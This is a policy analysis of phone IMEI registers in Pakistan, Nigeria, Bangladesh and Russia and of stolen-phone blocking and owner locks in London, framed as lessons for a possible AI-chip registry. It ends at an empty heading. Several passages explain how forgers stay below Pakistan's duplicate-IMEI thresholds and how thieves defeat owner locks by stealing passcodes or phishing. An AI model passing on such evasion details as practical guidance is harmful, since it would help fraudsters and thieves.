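Importers and manufacturers are responsible for registering phones on sale. In Nigeria, a company gets type approval for a model by submitting a prototype for tests, and then sends the regulator the IMEI of every handset. Oparada (2026) explains in *NCC Warns Nigerians Using ‘London-Used’ Phones in Nigeria* that approval of the model is not enough, because two phones of the same model can have different results. An official quoted by Okonji (2026) in *Protecting MNOs, Others with Device Checker System* says that an importer with 50,000 phones lists them all in a spreadsheet and uploads it.

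People who bring a phone from abroad have to register it themselves. Travellers to Bangladesh must provide a passport copy, an immigration stamp and proof of purchase, according to The Financial Express' *How NEIR fits Bangladesh into worldwide crackdown on mobile underworld* (2025). Visitors to Nigeria can use an unverified phone for up to 30 days a year in total.

Phones that are not approved lose service after a grace period. Pakistan's register is called the Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS). Its operating procedure, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *DIRBS SOP 2017* (2017), bases the length of the grace period on what is wrong with the phone. If the IMEI is genuine but nobody has registered the phone, the user has 60 days from the phone's first connection. If the IMEI is invalid, duplicated or stolen, the user gets a text message and has one day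 before losing service.

Pakistan's operators enforce this allowlist with a blocklist. Each day they send the authority a file of the IMEIs and SIMs on their networks. DIRBS compares the file with the approvals and returns a list of IMEIs to block, which the operators must load within 24 hours. New phones therefore stay connected if the central system fails, but an unapproved phone also always works at first. Nigeria has a grace period too, and Oparada warns buyers there that a phone connecting during a shop demonstration proves nothing about its status.

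### What an amnesty lets in

An amnesty for phones already in use spares millions of customers who did nothing wrong, but it also admits every fake on the network at the cut-off. Pakistan's procedure explicitly allowed phones with invalid or duplicated IMEIs to stay on the network for the rest of their useful life if they were active by 15 January 2019.

Postponing the cut-off lets in more smuggled phones. Pakistan first planned its cut-off for 20 October 2018, and an official told Arab News (*Time to disconnect as Pakistan looks to block mobile phones*) that phones in use until then would count as legal. The move to January gave smugglers almost three more months. Announcing a date also gives traders a reason to import stock early and connect it before the cut-off.

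Nigeria's amnesty was larger. Ibemere reports in *NCC Unveils USSD Code To Check Fake Phones, Registers 231 Million Devices* that the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) had registered about 231 million devices before its rules took full effect on 7 October 2026. That is roughly one per inhabitant, so the total may count some two-SIM phones twice or include phones that people no longer use. An NCC director promised not to blacklist earlier phones, but another official told Okonji only that older phones without type approval could keep working "within a given period of the device's lifetime".

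A registry of AI chips would face the same choice over chips sold before it opened. An amnesty would encourage holders to register them quickly, but it would also give a clean record to chips that smugglers had already diverted. The registry could ask for purchase records before accepting an older chip, which a data centre could provide far more easily than the owner of a second-hand phone could.

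### Tying a copied number to one SIM

Pakistan limits the damage from its amnesty by pairing each suspect IMEI with the SIM of the person using it. If five phones share an IMEI at the cut-off, DIRBS puts the IMEI on the blocklist and adds five pairs to an exception list, each consisting of the IMEI and one customer's SIM. When one of these customers connects, the operator's EIR finds the IMEI on the blocklist but admits the phone because the pair is on the exception list. The EIR refuses a sixth phone with the same IMEI because its SIM is not in any pair.

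Pairing stops the group of copies from growing and makes each copy harder to resell, because the buyer's SIM will not work in it without a new pairing. But a pair is two numbers and does not identify a handset, so one of the five customers could buy another phone with the same copied IMEI, move the SIM to it and keep service.

Copying an IMEI also harms the owner of the original phone. Under Pakistan's procedure, the authority asks users of a duplicated IMEI to prove that their phone is authentic. If the owner succeeds, the authority pairs the phone with the owner's SIM and adds the IMEI to the blocklist, which leaves the phone tied to that one SIM.

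All this depends on recognising duplicate IMEIs. *Device Homologation Best Practice* (Khalid, 2023), a set of slides by a director of the Pakistani authority, describes two tests that use the operators' daily files. The first compares a phone's behaviour with the GSMA's record for its TAC. If the record describes a 2G model but the phone connects over 4G, DIRBS marks it as a clone. A forger can avoid this by copying the IMEI of a 4G phone.

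The second test counts the telephone numbers that appear with an IMEI within 30 days. DIRBS marks the IMEI as a duplicate if there are at least eight and the average is above 2.5, and as a "duplicate large" if there are at least 60. The threshold protects families who share a phone and shopkeepers who test SIMs in one, but it also lets seven customers use copies of the same IMEI undetected, provided each keeps one number. A forger with a long list of genuine IMEIs can stay below the limit by using each of them a few times.

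### Nigeria's first weeks

Nigeria's figures for October and November 2026 count several different things, and news reports sometimes call them all phones. Most of the figures come from an NCC briefing reported in *NCC Flags 1.58 Million Fake Phone IDs* (Oparada, 2026).

| Unit | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 6.95 million | Phones and other equipment that importers and dealers registered |
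| IMEIs | 14.5 million | The numbers of those devices |
| IMEI checks | 8.8 million | Checks on importers' entries |
| Irregular entries | 607,000 | Entries that failed a check for any reason |
| IMEIs | 10,721 | Irregular entries absent from the GSMA's database |
| IMEIs | 1.58 million | Fake or cloned numbers restricted on new SIMs, 1–24 November |
| SIM-device pairs | About 3.56 million | Restrictions across the four operators |

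The first two rows are consistent, since most of the devices have two SIM slots. The commission had opened accounts for 874 importers and dealers, and 537 of them had uploaded IMEIs. Only 149 held a licence from the NCC, while others were still applying.

About 7% of the checks found a problem, but usually not a fake. The causes included badly formatted numbers and incomplete specifications, and the NCC said importers could correct many of these errors by resubmitting. The 10,721 numbers absent from the GSMA's database were less than 2% of the irregular entries. Okonji reports that these numbers may have been cloned, but a cloned number would normally have a TAC in the database, so they were more likely invented.

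The low number of fakes is weak evidence about the phones on the Nigerian market, because importers who upload their stock expect it to pass and smugglers have no reason to upload anything. The restrictions on the networks give a better idea of the problem because they also affect people who never dealt with the NCC.

The 3.56 million restrictions count pairs of an IMEI and a SIM, not phones that stopped working. More than 2.8 million involved an older phone with a fake or invalid IMEI and a new SIM, a combination the networks refused after 24 hours. As with Pakistan's pairing, the amnesty protected the old phone with its old SIM but not with another one. A person who tried two new SIMs in such a phone would add two restrictions to the total, and could still go back to the original SIM. On average, each restricted IMEI appeared in a little over two pairs. Some of these IMEIs probably belonged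 to one phone used with several SIMs, and others to several phones sharing the same IMEI.

Few users seem to have resolved the problem. The NCC sent 5.46 million text messages between 15 and 24 November. Afterwards, users verified 75,357 phones and the commission confirmed and admitted 10,737 older ones, a total of fewer than two phones for every 100 messages. Some subscribers may have received several messages, and others may have gone back to their old SIM. Ibemere reports that several people who received earlier warnings had bought their phones from Nigerian shops, so the sellers may have failed to register them. The NCC advises that a failed check does not prove a phone is counterfeit.

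The register is too new to show whether Nigerians have switched to approved phones. Finding out would require at least a year of sales figures and a count of IMEIs copied from phones that importers registered.

### Bangladesh's register without refusals

Bangladesh shows how hard it can be to start blocking unapproved phones. The country taxed imported phones at about 61% of their value to protect local assemblers. Prothom Alo's *NEIR* cites a popular model that cost 60,000 taka from an authorised seller and 38,000 taka in a neighbourhood shop. Local manufacturers wanted a register that would shut out the cheaper phones. The telecommunications regulator, the BTRC, had started one in 2021, but without the function to block illegal imports.

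The BTRC planned to launch a full version, the National Equipment Identity Register (NEIR), on 16 December 2025. On 7 December, phone traders surrounded the BTRC's offices and blocked roads, and the regulator postponed the launch to 1 January 2026. The government also cut the tax burden to about 43.5%. On launch day, a group of traders attacked and vandalised the BTRC's building, according to *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026).

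The next day, an official promised that the BTRC would not disconnect any illegal or cloned phone for 90 days. But the new system had already suspended about 1.1 million SIMs by mistake, Prothom Alo reports. Loading the operators' old records took about 24 hours, during which customers kept buying SIMs and changing phones, and NEIR did not recognise some of the new data. The BTRC restored the SIMs after complaints from customers and messages from operators.

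Many customers who looked themselves up on the NEIR website saw 30 or 40 phones listed under their identity card. One man saw 53, 42 of them apparently registered in December, though he had last bought a phone in the country four years earlier. Operators had uploaded more than three billion records, including old ones, and the website showed the upload date as the registration date. NEIR also links phones to people through their SIMs, so it listed every phone that had ever held a SIM bought with that person's card.

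The BTRC also admitted that some of the phones belonged to strangers who had obtained SIMs with other people's identity cards. Archiving old records will not correct those entries. They show that a list of holders is unreliable when the identity checks behind it are weak.

On 3 January, the ministry published the IMEIs that appeared most often. Dhaka Tribune's *NEIR uncovers massive use of clone, fake IMEI phones across networks* (2026) gives the list, which includes the following:

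| Number sent to the network | Official count |
|---|---|
| 99999999999999 | 39,122,534 |
| 440015202000 | 1,949,088 |
| 35227301738634 | 1,758,848 |
| 35275101952326 | 1,523,571 |
| 0 | 586,331 |
| 86740002031661 | 463,017 |
| 86740002031662 | 413,814 |

For the first row, the ministry counted combinations of identity document, telephone number and IMEI over ten years, though several news outlets reported the total as 39 million phones. One phone that had held five SIMs would count five times, and some of the equipment may have been cameras and other connected devices. The ministry described the other rows as active devices, but these totals may have a similar weakness because operators can't see handsets directly either.

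Three of the IMEIs, a row of nines, a single zero and a 12-digit number, would fail the simplest checks, which India ordered its operators to apply in 2009. The others look like genuine IMEIs without the check digit, so an operator would need to compare many connections to notice anything wrong. The last two differ by one, as the IMEIs of a two-SIM phone often would. Their totals are similar, which would be consistent with someone copying both numbers from a single phone hundreds of thousands of times.

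In July, after the 90 days had ended, Ajker Patrika's *মোবাইল ফোনসেট নিবন্ধন* (2026), a report in Bengali, found that the BTRC had still not blocked any phone. NEIR held 770.6 million IMEIs, including 411.8 million on the "grey list" of unapproved numbers, while the country had about 180 million SIMs. The BTRC said that the number of phones could not be worked out from the number of IMEIs.

The BTRC's chairman gave practical reasons for the delay, but politics also played a large part. Prothom Alo's *অবৈধ ফোন বন্ধে আবার উদ্যোগ* (2026), also in Bengali, reports that after the traders' protests, and with a general election due in February, the register ran without automatic blocking. The new government has not hurried either, because it wants legal phones to become cheaper first, but their prices rose despite the tax cut. One brand's phone that cost 13,000 taka at the start of the year cost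 about 18,000 by September, and the trade blamed the world price of memory chips.

The BTRC now proposes to begin on 1 January 2027, in two stages. The first would restrict illegally made and imported phones but leave those with cloned IMEIs connected, according to a second Ajker Patrika report. A trader could then get a smuggled phone onto the networks by giving it a copied IMEI, so the first stage would encourage the cloning that the second is supposed to stop.

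Bangladesh legally imports very few phones. *Bangladesh's phone registry remains stalled as millions of cloned-identity devices stay connected* (2026) gives official figures of 25,000 legal imports in July, none in August and 40 in September. Local factories made 1.645 million phones in September, half of them basic 2G models. Cutting the tax without blocking unofficial phones has evidently not been enough to bring imports into legal channels.

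### Pakistan since 2019

Pakistan has refused unapproved phones since January 2019, so its register has the longest record of the three. The telecommunications authority credits it with blocking about 100 million devices. The News' *PTA blocks nearly 100m mobile devices* (2026) breaks this down into 868,000 lost or stolen phones, nearly 72 million fakes and about 27 million phones with duplicate or cloned IMEIs, and reports these as the total for the 2024–25 fiscal year.

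These figures are almost certainly running totals. In July 2025, just after that year ended, CW Pakistan's *PTA Blocks Over 55 Million Fake Phones* (2025) reported that the authority had blocked 826,000 stolen phones through DIRBS. It could not have blocked more stolen phones in one year than in all the years since the register began.

It is also unclear whether the 100 million are phones or IMEIs. An official quoted by Daily Times (2021) said DIRBS had by then found 880,780 duplicated IMEIs in use with 5.28 million telephone numbers. The problem therefore looks about six times larger when counted in telephone numbers than in IMEIs.

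Import figures are better evidence of the register's effect, because a phone that crosses the border legally leaves a customs record. Khalid's slides give these numbers, in millions of phones:

| Year | Commercial imports | Local assembly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21.36 | 0.29 | 21.65 |
| 2017 | 18.11 | 1.72 | 19.83 |
| 2018 | 12.07 | 5.20 | 17.27 |
| 2019 | 16.28 | 11.74 | 28.02 |
| 2020 | 24.51 | 13.05 | 37.56 |
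| 2021 | 10.26 | 24.66 | 34.92 |
| 2022 | 1.53 | 21.94 | 23.47 |

The legal supply of phones more than doubled in the two years after DIRBS began to refuse phones. Demand is unlikely to have doubled so fast, so many buyers probably switched from smuggled phones to legal ones. Comparing with 2018 somewhat overstates the register's effect, because legal imports had been falling for two years by then. The legal supply was still 73% higher in 2020 than in 2016.

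Local assembly is harder to attribute to the register, because it had already grown from 0.29 million phones to 5.20 million before 2019. The sharp switch from imports to assembly came in 2021, after Pakistan introduced a manufacturing policy and began authorising factories under new regulations. DIRBS may have been necessary for this, since few companies would build a factory to compete with untaxed phones. But it treats taxed imports and locally assembled phones alike, so it can't explain why assembly replaced imports. The legal supply then fell by a third in 2022 with the register still in force, so wider economic conditions also matter a great deal.

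The authority's tax comparison has a similar problem. Khalid compares 22 billion rupees of customs revenue before DIRBS with more than 148 billion for 2019 to 2021. Spread over about three years, the second figure averages roughly 49 billion a year, a little over twice the first. Part of the increase may have come from higher duties or more expensive phones. The 148 billion includes payments from people who registered phones they had brought in themselves, who paid 31 billion rupees between March 2019 and September 2022. These payments are the part of the revenue most clearly due to the register, because travellers who did not pay would have lost service.

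ProPakistani's *PTA Blocks Nearly 100 Million Mobile Devices in One Year* (2026) reports that, according to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, locally made phones were more than 95% of the phones on Pakistani networks by 2025. That figure may miscount smuggled phones, because a phone with an IMEI copied from a locally made model would also look local.

PhoneWorld's *How IMEI Cloning Fuels Pakistan’s Fake Phone Market* reports that the local manufacturers' association told the authority that smugglers were copying IMEIs from genuine, duty-paid phones. Industry insiders put the informal market at 10% to 40% of sales, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. The manufacturers want stricter enforcement against their competitors and may be exaggerating, but their complaint is plausible given the gap in Pakistan's duplicate test.

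The authority supplements its network checks with police work. Digital Rights Monitor reports raids, arrests and confiscations under a 2016 law on electronic crime, which the authority also applies to using and selling unregistered or cloned phones. Such raids are evidently still needed after more than seven years of blocking.

### Russia's one-hour deadlines

Russia is building a national IMEI database as part of a second package of anti-fraud measures. According to AndroidInsider.ru, a government decree requires operators to report a new phone within an hour after it connects with a customer's SIM. The Federal Customs Service will supply data on imported equipment. If the database marks an IMEI as prohibited, operators must block it within an hour.

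Phones can be prohibited for reasons other than theft. Government-designated authorities can list phones that do not meet "established security requirements", and courts can also order a listing. The stated aims include fighting terrorism and making the phone trade more transparent. AndroidInsider.ru expects the greatest risk to fall on buyers of phones that entered the country without clearing customs, but the system is still being built and has not led to mass disconnections.

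The one-hour deadline between listing and blocking helps against a thief who wants to sell a phone quickly. It would also spread a mistake quickly, and Bangladesh's 1.1 million wrongful suspensions show how large a mistake can be. Nigeria and Pakistan send most users a warning before they lose service, but under the one-hour deadline an owner is likely to learn of an error when the phone stops working.

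### Linking phones to people

An allowlist could consist of IMEIs alone, but the registers in Pakistan and Bangladesh also link each phone to a SIM. Pakistan's operators upload a daily record of each IMEI with the SIM's account number and telephone number. Bangladesh's NEIR also links the SIM to a national identity card, and therefore the phone to a named person.

B M Mainul Hossain, a professor of information technology at the University of Dhaka, told Prothom Alo that registering both SIMs and phones to individuals makes it easier to build profiles of them and gives the state more scope for surveillance. He compared such practices to those of a police state. He also warned that people could be implicated in crimes committed with phones registered in their names without their knowledge, which is a realistic worry because strangers' phones appeared under people's identity cards in January.

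The BTRC's chairman replied that the government was "simply surfacing existing information". This is partly true, because operators already held these records. But a police officer who once had to ask four companies could now consult one database, and an intruder who got into it would have the whole country's records. The government said it had added access tokens and query limits. It announced only after the launch that it had ordered new security tests and would require people to verify their identity before looking up their phones.

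Officials argue that the link helps to solve crimes. The Bangladeshi government cites a central bank report that 73% of digital fraud cases involve unregistered devices. That may be only moderately above such devices' share of all phones, because unofficial phones are a large part of the Bangladeshi market and more than half of the IMEIs in NEIR are on the grey list. Prothom Alo also points out that Bangladesh has required fingerprints for SIM registration since 2016, and that criminals have responded by misusing other people's fingerprints.

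In Nigeria, the NCC has repeated that its system "is not a surveillance tool". Ibemere reports in *NCC Launches NG-IMEI Scanner to Help Nigerians Spot Fake, Cloned Phones* that, according to an official, it does not access messages, photographs, contacts or financial information, or disclose a phone's location. This addresses the fear that the state could see what is on a phone, but not the concern about who can see which SIM is in which phone. Okonji reports that law enforcement agencies have access to the platform.

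Regulators could hold less personal data, but a register without SIM data could not detect copied IMEIs or pair a phone with its user. Detecting a copy requires seeing that several SIMs are using the same IMEI, and pairing requires storing the user's SIM. The register could still catch invented IMEIs and unpaid duty on phones with genuine ones. One compromise would be to replace account and telephone numbers with codes that only the operator can reverse. The regulator could then count the SIMs using an IMEI without learning whose they are.

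## Whether blocking reduced phone theft

Operators block stolen phones in the hope of reducing theft. This works only if home networks refuse the phone, the refusal lowers its resale price, and the lower price deters thieves. Even when home networks refuse a phone, its price may not fall enough to deter thieves if buyers in another country can use it. Much of the recent evidence comes from London, where a parliamentary inquiry and several large police operations have shown where stolen phones go and what they sell for.

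### What would count as evidence

Showing that home networks refuse stolen phones requires tracking a set of reported IMEIs and counting how many return to service in the same country. India's register does part of this by recording blocked phones that reappear with a new SIM.

The best evidence that blocking lowers a phone's value would be prices for blocked and unblocked phones of the same model. A low street price alone would not show this, because stolen goods usually sell at a discount.

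A fall in thefts is the hardest outcome to attribute to blocking, because theft also depends on policing, phone prices and how careful people are in the street. As in India, a convincing study would need a comparison group, such as phones or cities unaffected by blocking.

Jason Smith of the GSMA told Mobile News that thefts reported by participating operators have stayed at about 1% of active subscribers a year for several years. That would be at least 10 million phones a year among the billion users he said the exchange helps to protect. The steady rate doesn't show whether blocking reduces theft, because the GSMA's global figures have no comparison group and theft might have risen without blocking. Smith acknowledged that effectiveness is hard to measure globally because countries report theft differently.

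### London's phones go abroad

British operators have long blocked stolen phones. At a House of Commons hearing in June 2025, the MP Martin Wrigley recalled writing a system for the operator Orange 30 years earlier that blocked lost and stolen phones (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief digital officer, told the committee that blocking in the UK was "not perfect but it is not too bad". He mentioned one weakness, that operators may block only one of a phone's IMEIs.

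Even so, people in London reported about 80,000 stolen smartphones in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. Blocking on British networks didn't prevent this rise, although thefts might have risen further without it.

Around mid-2024, the Met gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of roughly 4,000 stolen phones and asked which countries they had reconnected in. Based on the answers, Scates estimated that about 75% of stolen phones go abroad. Algeria received about 28%, and China and Hong Kong together received another 28%.

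Commander James Conway, the Met's lead on phone theft at the time, told the committee that about 75% of the exported phones in the sample were in use again overseas. Both officers were probably describing the same result, because Apple and Google can usually tell that a phone is abroad only once it connects there. Multiplying the two percentages to conclude that 56% of stolen phones found a new user abroad would therefore probably be a mistake. BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* supports this reading, since it gives the Met's estimate that 78% of stolen devices later connected to overseas networks. The sample may not be fully representative, because victims don't always know their phone's IMEI.

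This pattern suggests that blocking works reasonably well on British networks and that thieves have adapted by exporting phones. Scates said criminals were moving their business to countries with poor coverage by the GSMA's exchange, including much of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. Steve Race, a member of the committee, said he had blocked and wiped his stolen phone, then tracked it to south London and, within two days, to Algeria.

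Blocking may not be the only reason for the exports. Conway pointed to demand from places where smartphones are hard to get legitimately. The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026) reports that one gang's phones sold for up to $5,000, far more than most new phones cost in Britain. That can't be a typical price, but if buyers abroad pay more than buyers in London, gangs have a reason to export phones even without a blocklist.

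According to Scates, criminal gangs paid £300 to £400 for a stolen phone that cost £1,000 to £1,300 new, roughly a third of the original price. Smith argues that blocking significantly lowers street prices where operators take part, because the phones are then useful only for parts. In London, export seems to have kept prices well above the value of the parts. There is no price for a comparable unblocked phone, so the discount due to blocking is unknown.

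### How the phones leave

Young people on bikes steal the phones, sometimes 10 or 20 in one outing, and wrap them in foil or put them in signal-blocking bags to prevent tracking. They pass the phones to handlers, who collect enough for a shipment. Conway told the committee that some phones leave as freight and others in the luggage of couriers who carry a handful at a time. British border checks have largely focused on illegal imports, which makes exports harder to stop.

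The largest case began in December 2024, when staff at a warehouse near Heathrow found a box of about 1,000 iPhones on its way to Hong Kong. Owners had been trying to track their phones, and police footage shows an alarm sounding inside a package. Officers intercepted more shipments and identified suspects from fingerprints on the packaging. They found several hundred phones in a car and another 2,000 in properties linked to two of the suspects. In September 2026, a court sentenced three members of the gang to prison terms of six and a half to nine and a half years.

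The National reports that the gang sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, and that police put this at around 40% of the phones stolen in London during that period. But the Met recorded about 153,000 phone thefts and robberies over those two years, and 40,000 would be 26% of that, so the 40% figure must cover only part of the period. Either share would make the gang a major part of the trade.

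Some thieves also make money from what is on the phone. Conway described four people with links to Algeria, convicted in November 2024, whose network also got into victims' bank and cryptocurrency accounts. Police estimated those thefts at £5.1 million. Blocking a phone's IMEI doesn't stop this kind of fraud, so thieves still have a reason to steal phones they can't resell.

### Why an owner lock works abroad

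An owner lock ties a phone to its owner's account with the manufacturer or the maker of its operating system. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in 2013 and turns it on automatically when an owner enables Find My, the service for locating a lost phone. If a thief erases a locked iPhone, it must contact Apple's servers before it can be set up again, and Apple won't activate it without the owner's password. Google's equivalent for Android phones, factory reset protection, requires the previous owner's account details after a reset.

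A blocklist works only on networks that use it, but Activation Lock works on any network because an iPhone has to contact Apple's servers during setup. The lock also prevents use over Wi-Fi, which a network block does not. Google's lock is tied to the account rather than the IMEI, so changing the IMEI should not remove it. A lock of this kind would work on AI chips only if they had a similar need to contact their maker.

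The lock depends on information that a thief can steal from the owner. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the committee that some thieves watch people enter their passcodes in bars before taking their phones. Others send victims messages that appear to come from a trusted company and ask for the account password, or threaten victims into removing the phone from their account.

Apple responded in 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. As Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) explains, a thief who knows only the passcode can no longer change the account password. Away from familiar places, even the owner has to pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan to change it. The feature can inconvenience owners. Apple director Gary Davis told the committee that his wife had to go home to unlock her iPhone after a fall damaged its face-recognition camera.

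By mid-2025, more than 55% of eligible devices in the UK had the feature on. In 2026 Apple turned it on by default in iOS 26.4, according to TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference*, which also reports that Apple was said to have fixed a flaw that let thieves reset phones with illicit software.

### iPhones and Samsungs after 2013

iPhone thefts in London fell by 24% within months of the launch of Activation Lock, while thefts of Samsung phones, which did not have the lock, rose by 3%. These figures come from a report by Secure Our Smartphones, a US initiative, cited in IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*.

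This comparison is better evidence than the total number of thefts, because both brands were used in the same streets, under the same police. A police campaign, a wet winter or more careful pedestrians should have affected both. The difference of 27 percentage points therefore suggests that the lock made iPhones less attractive to steal.

The comparison doesn't prove that locking iPhones reduced theft, though. Apple's share of the phones in use may have changed at the same time. The comparison also covers only a few months, and iPhone owners may have bought new phones or upgraded old ones at different times from Samsung owners. If owners of locked iPhones became less likely to report a theft, recorded thefts would have fallen faster than actual thefts.

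Thieves may also have switched from iPhones to Samsungs, in which case the lock moved some thefts instead of preventing them. But the rise in Samsung thefts was small. It could have offset the fall in iPhone thefts only if thieves had previously taken eight Samsungs for every iPhone. Some thieves may also have switched to other brands.

Other claims for locks are harder to assess. Dion Price, chief executive of the phone-locking company Trustonic, told the committee that a California requirement to turn on locks by default had cut phone theft by about half before the effect faded. He offered no data, and his company sells a system that he presented as the solution. He also said that one customer in Mexico had cut losses on phones sold on credit from 35% to less than 1% over 18 months, but those losses include fraud and unpaid instalments, so they don't measure street theft. He said that when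 one company started locking its phones, thieves typically took six to nine months to turn to its competitors, which suggests that they move on to easier targets.

### When the locks failed

The early fall in iPhone thefts did not last. By 2024, about 80% of the phones reported stolen to the Met were Apple devices. Owners may be more likely to report expensive iPhones stolen, but thieves were evidently still willing to take them.

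According to Davis, 91% of Apple's users in the UK had Activation Lock on by then. Suppose 80 of every 100 stolen phones were iPhones and seven of those had the lock off. If the lock had always held, at most 27 of the 100 phones would have been in use again (those seven and the 20 phones of other brands), but the Met estimated about 75.

Either thieves were getting past the lock on a large scale, or many of the phones were still locked when they connected abroad. Later police statements point to the first explanation. In June 2026, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that most stolen phones had been returning to use a few months earlier because of security flaws, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. He said that the share returning to use had since fallen from about 80% to 20% or less. That is a fall of 60 percentage points, or three-quarters of the original share, though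 some reports described it as a 60% fall.

That would be a large improvement, but the evidence is still early. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026) says more cautiously that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not returned to use. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the phones had been missing. A phone stolen in May might still be in a handler's store in June and reach a buyer in August, so a recent sample will tend to show fewer reactivations than an older one.

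### Thefts since 2024

Phone theft in London has fallen since 2024. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives totals for thefts and robberies, which can be converted to monthly averages.

| Period | Offences | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 | 6,787 |
| January–August 2025 | 49,136 | 6,142 |
| September–December 2025 | 22,731 | 5,683 |
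| January–July 2026 | 35,830 | 5,119 |
| August 2026 | 3,963 | 3,963 |

The decline was well under way before Apple's changes in 2026, so those changes can't have started it. They may have accelerated it, since the figure for August 2026 is much lower than the average for the previous seven months. But one month is too little data to tell, and some of the difference may be seasonal. The August 2026 figure was also about 20% higher than that for August 2022, when the Met recorded 3,311 offences.

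The National reports a larger fall, of 29%, in the year to August 2026, but its own totals went from 71,979 to 55,797, a drop of 22%. The 29% seems to come from dividing the difference by the later total instead of the earlier one.

Policing is the obvious alternative explanation. The Met has used drones, fast electric motorcycles and live facial recognition in the areas worst affected. In September 2026 it arrested more than 700 people, carried out over 50 search warrants and visited 220 second-hand phone shops. At the 2025 hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse offered another explanation, that Londoners had learned not to take out their phones as they left Underground stations.

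Comparing Westminster with London as a whole gives a rough test of whether policing or Apple's software updates reduced theft. IBTimes UK reports that phone thefts in Westminster fell by 45.8% in the first months of 2026, while thefts and robberies across London fell by 18% in the year to May. Apple's updates reached iPhones throughout London, so they are unlikely to explain why thefts fell so much more in Westminster. Concentrated policing is a more likely reason, though some thieves may have moved to other boroughs.

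The best way to separate the effects would be to repeat the 2013 comparison using monthly theft counts by brand. If the new lock is working, iPhone thefts should have fallen faster than Android thefts since the update, both in areas with extra police and in areas without.

### Dismantling for parts

A thief who can't sell a working phone can still sell its screen, cameras and circuit boards. Neither a network block nor an ordinary owner lock prevents this. Price estimated that 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide were sold for parts. In the Met's sample, the share could have been as high as about a quarter, but that quarter would also include phones that were broken, in storage or never connected again.

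Apple considers the parts market potentially significant. It told MPs that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more in total than the whole phone, and that genuine parts sell at a premium because electronic components are hard to counterfeit. Rowley expects thieves to turn to parts as locks improve, but he believes there is less profit in them. Both could be right, because dismantling a phone takes skill and time, and the seller has to find a buyer for each part.

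In October 2024, Apple extended Activation Lock to some components. If a repairer installs a part from a locked iPhone, the customer sees a warning during the repair. The part still works in another iPhone of the same model, but it can't perform at its best if it needs pairing. This should lower the price of stolen parts without making them worthless.

Zotovic warned that if gangs need a certain income, halving the value of each phone might lead them to steal more phones. She therefore argued for removing the value completely. London's figures show no such increase so far. Thefts continued to fall after the police reported fewer reactivations, although heavier policing could be hiding the effect.

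Better phone security makes the owner's password more valuable to a thief. In the latest sign of adaptation, the Metropolitan Police reported in October 2026 that, as security improved, criminals were relying more on tricking or threatening victims into giving up their account details.

### Should Apple and Google use the blocklist?

In October 2023, the Met asked Apple and Google to stop phones reported lost or stolen from connecting to their online services. The police would supply the IMEIs. This would add a worldwide check to a system that depends on local operators. Scates told the committee that the GSMA and Recipero, a company with a similar database, were happy to share their data with Apple and Google. The Met also wanted locked phones to display their IMEIs, so that officers who stopped a suspect could identify the phone and its owner.

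Apple's main objection was that people could have phones blocked maliciously. Davis said that every month more than 1,000 people impersonate Apple users to try to get their data or delete their accounts. Someone who could get a phone onto a worldwide list could use that power for blackmail. Apple also worried that focusing on IMEIs would distract from the trade in parts.

The police replied that Vodafone had told them it saw no significant abuse of network blocking, and that companies could reverse a mistaken block. This is reassuring, but a block that worked worldwide would do more harm if abused than one that worked only on some networks. Requiring a police report would reduce the risk, and Davis said that Apple was not opposed to discussing reports that came from the police.

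Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, gave a different reason. He said that operators use the IMEI because it identifies the phone's modem, while Google deals with its users through their accounts and can already lock a stolen phone that way. Operators built the GSMA's list for their own use, and using it for another purpose would need agreement across the industry.

Wrigley thought this missed the point, because an account lock protects Google's services while the IMEI identifies the handset. A thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password can remove the account, and the owner lock with it, but the IMEI would stay on the blocklist until the organisation that reported it withdrew the entry. Because the two checks fail in different ways, together they would be harder to defeat than either alone.

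A blocklist check would still have the weaknesses of the IMEI, though. A thief could change the number, and if someone copied an honest owner's IMEI, that owner could lose access to online services everywhere. Zotovic expected the measure to help, but not dramatically, partly because users of some phones can install apps without using the official services.

Malthouse suggested a commercial motive for the delay. Victims and insurers spend about £50 million a year replacing phones stolen in London, and the stolen phones' new users may also pay for apps and services. Davis denied that Apple benefits from theft. The £50 million is small next to the $31.37 billion Apple spent on research and development in its 2024 financial year, although sales linked to theft worldwide would be much larger. Davis also complained that the police were sending Apple too few requests for data about stolen phones.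 Apple says it answers them within 48 hours on average.

Apple softened its position during the inquiry, saying in its written evidence that it was "now considering" how to block phones by IMEI. According to Professional Security's *MPs ask for answers to mobile phone theft*, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, later wrote to the home secretary to ask why technology companies had not introduced cloud-based blocking or locks linked to the IMEI. In March 2026, Rowley told the companies to act or face a call for legislation.

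The agreement that followed in June gave the police part of what they wanted. Rowley said in the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* that the force and Apple were routinely sharing intelligence on stolen devices for the first time. The Met supplies the identifiers of stolen phones, and Apple tracks whether they are used again. According to IBTimes UK, the owner still has to mark a phone as lost through Find My to make it unusable, which is different from Apple refusing every phone on the operators' blocklist.

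Google says it has expanded the protections on by default for phones in the UK, and Samsung is working with the Home Office on similar measures. The Met welcomed the progress, but in October 2026 it was still asking the government to consider legislation that would make companies keep their commitments. It also wants manufacturers to publish how many stolen phones return to use.

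## How AI chips are identified and where they could be checked

An AI accelerator can run in a data centre without contacting any outside server, whereas an iPhone has to contact Apple's servers during setup. But some accelerators can prove which device they are, while a phone reports its IMEI without proving that the number is its own.

### Serial numbers, fused identifiers and keys

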